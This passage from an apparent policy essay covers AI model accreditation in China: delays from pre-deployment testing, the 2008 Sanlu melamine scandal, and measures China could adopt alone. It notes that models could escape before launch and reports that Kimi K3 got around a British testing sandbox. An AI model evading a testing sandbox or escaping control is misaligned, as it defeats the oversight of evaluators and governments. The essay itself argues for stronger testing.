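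How much accreditation slows developers also depends on when the state requires testing. If each model spends a month in testing before release while its developer trains the next one, every release comes a month late, but the lag doesn't grow. If developers also have to wait a month before using a model in-house, and they rely on each model to build its successor, the delays add up. After six generations they would be six months behind. Testing before in-house use matters for safety because a model can escape before its launch, but it needs to be much quicker than testing for release, or developers will have a good reason to evade it.

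Accreditation can also protect the state from its own companies. In 2008 Chinese infant formula contaminated with melamine made about 300,000 babies ill and killed six. Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, had been exempt from quality inspections. Such exemptions for trusted companies had been good for business until the scandal ruined the industry's reputation. The government quickly scrapped them, but many countries still banned Chinese dairy products, and Chinese parents went on buying foreign formula for years.

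Chinese AI companies could face a similar problem. The Straits Times reported in September that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the British institute's testing sandbox the month before. If China doesn't find such faults in its own models, foreign testers will find some and announce them. Bessent already describes Chinese models as "dangerous" and says attackers use them. A Chinese certificate probably wouldn't change his mind, but a record of serious testing, including some published refusals to accredit models, might persuade buyers in countries that haven't taken sides.

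### What China could adopt alone

Without American consent, China could require its own developers to submit frontier models for testing, restrict the release of those that fail, and make companies report incidents at home. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside bodies testing open models. The government could make those assessments compulsory for frontier models and publish enough of the results for foreigners to repeat the assessments.

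Some of the scientists' other demands depend on the cooperation of at least one other country. China can't make American developers respect red lines, and its institute could do nothing about an attack on Chinese networks by an American model. A useful pause, mutual recognition and checks on secret training would all require an agreement with the United States. The incident channel also needs American participation, but China could decide on its own which events to report and have an institute ready to judge them.

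China could also plan for cases where its leaders want to release a model that has failed its tests. If the rules allowed no exceptions, testers would face pressure to change the result. It would be safer to let the State Council overrule a refusal in writing, for a limited time and with conditions, such as limiting the model to teams that defend important networks. The leadership could still respond to a rival, and the failure would stay on record.
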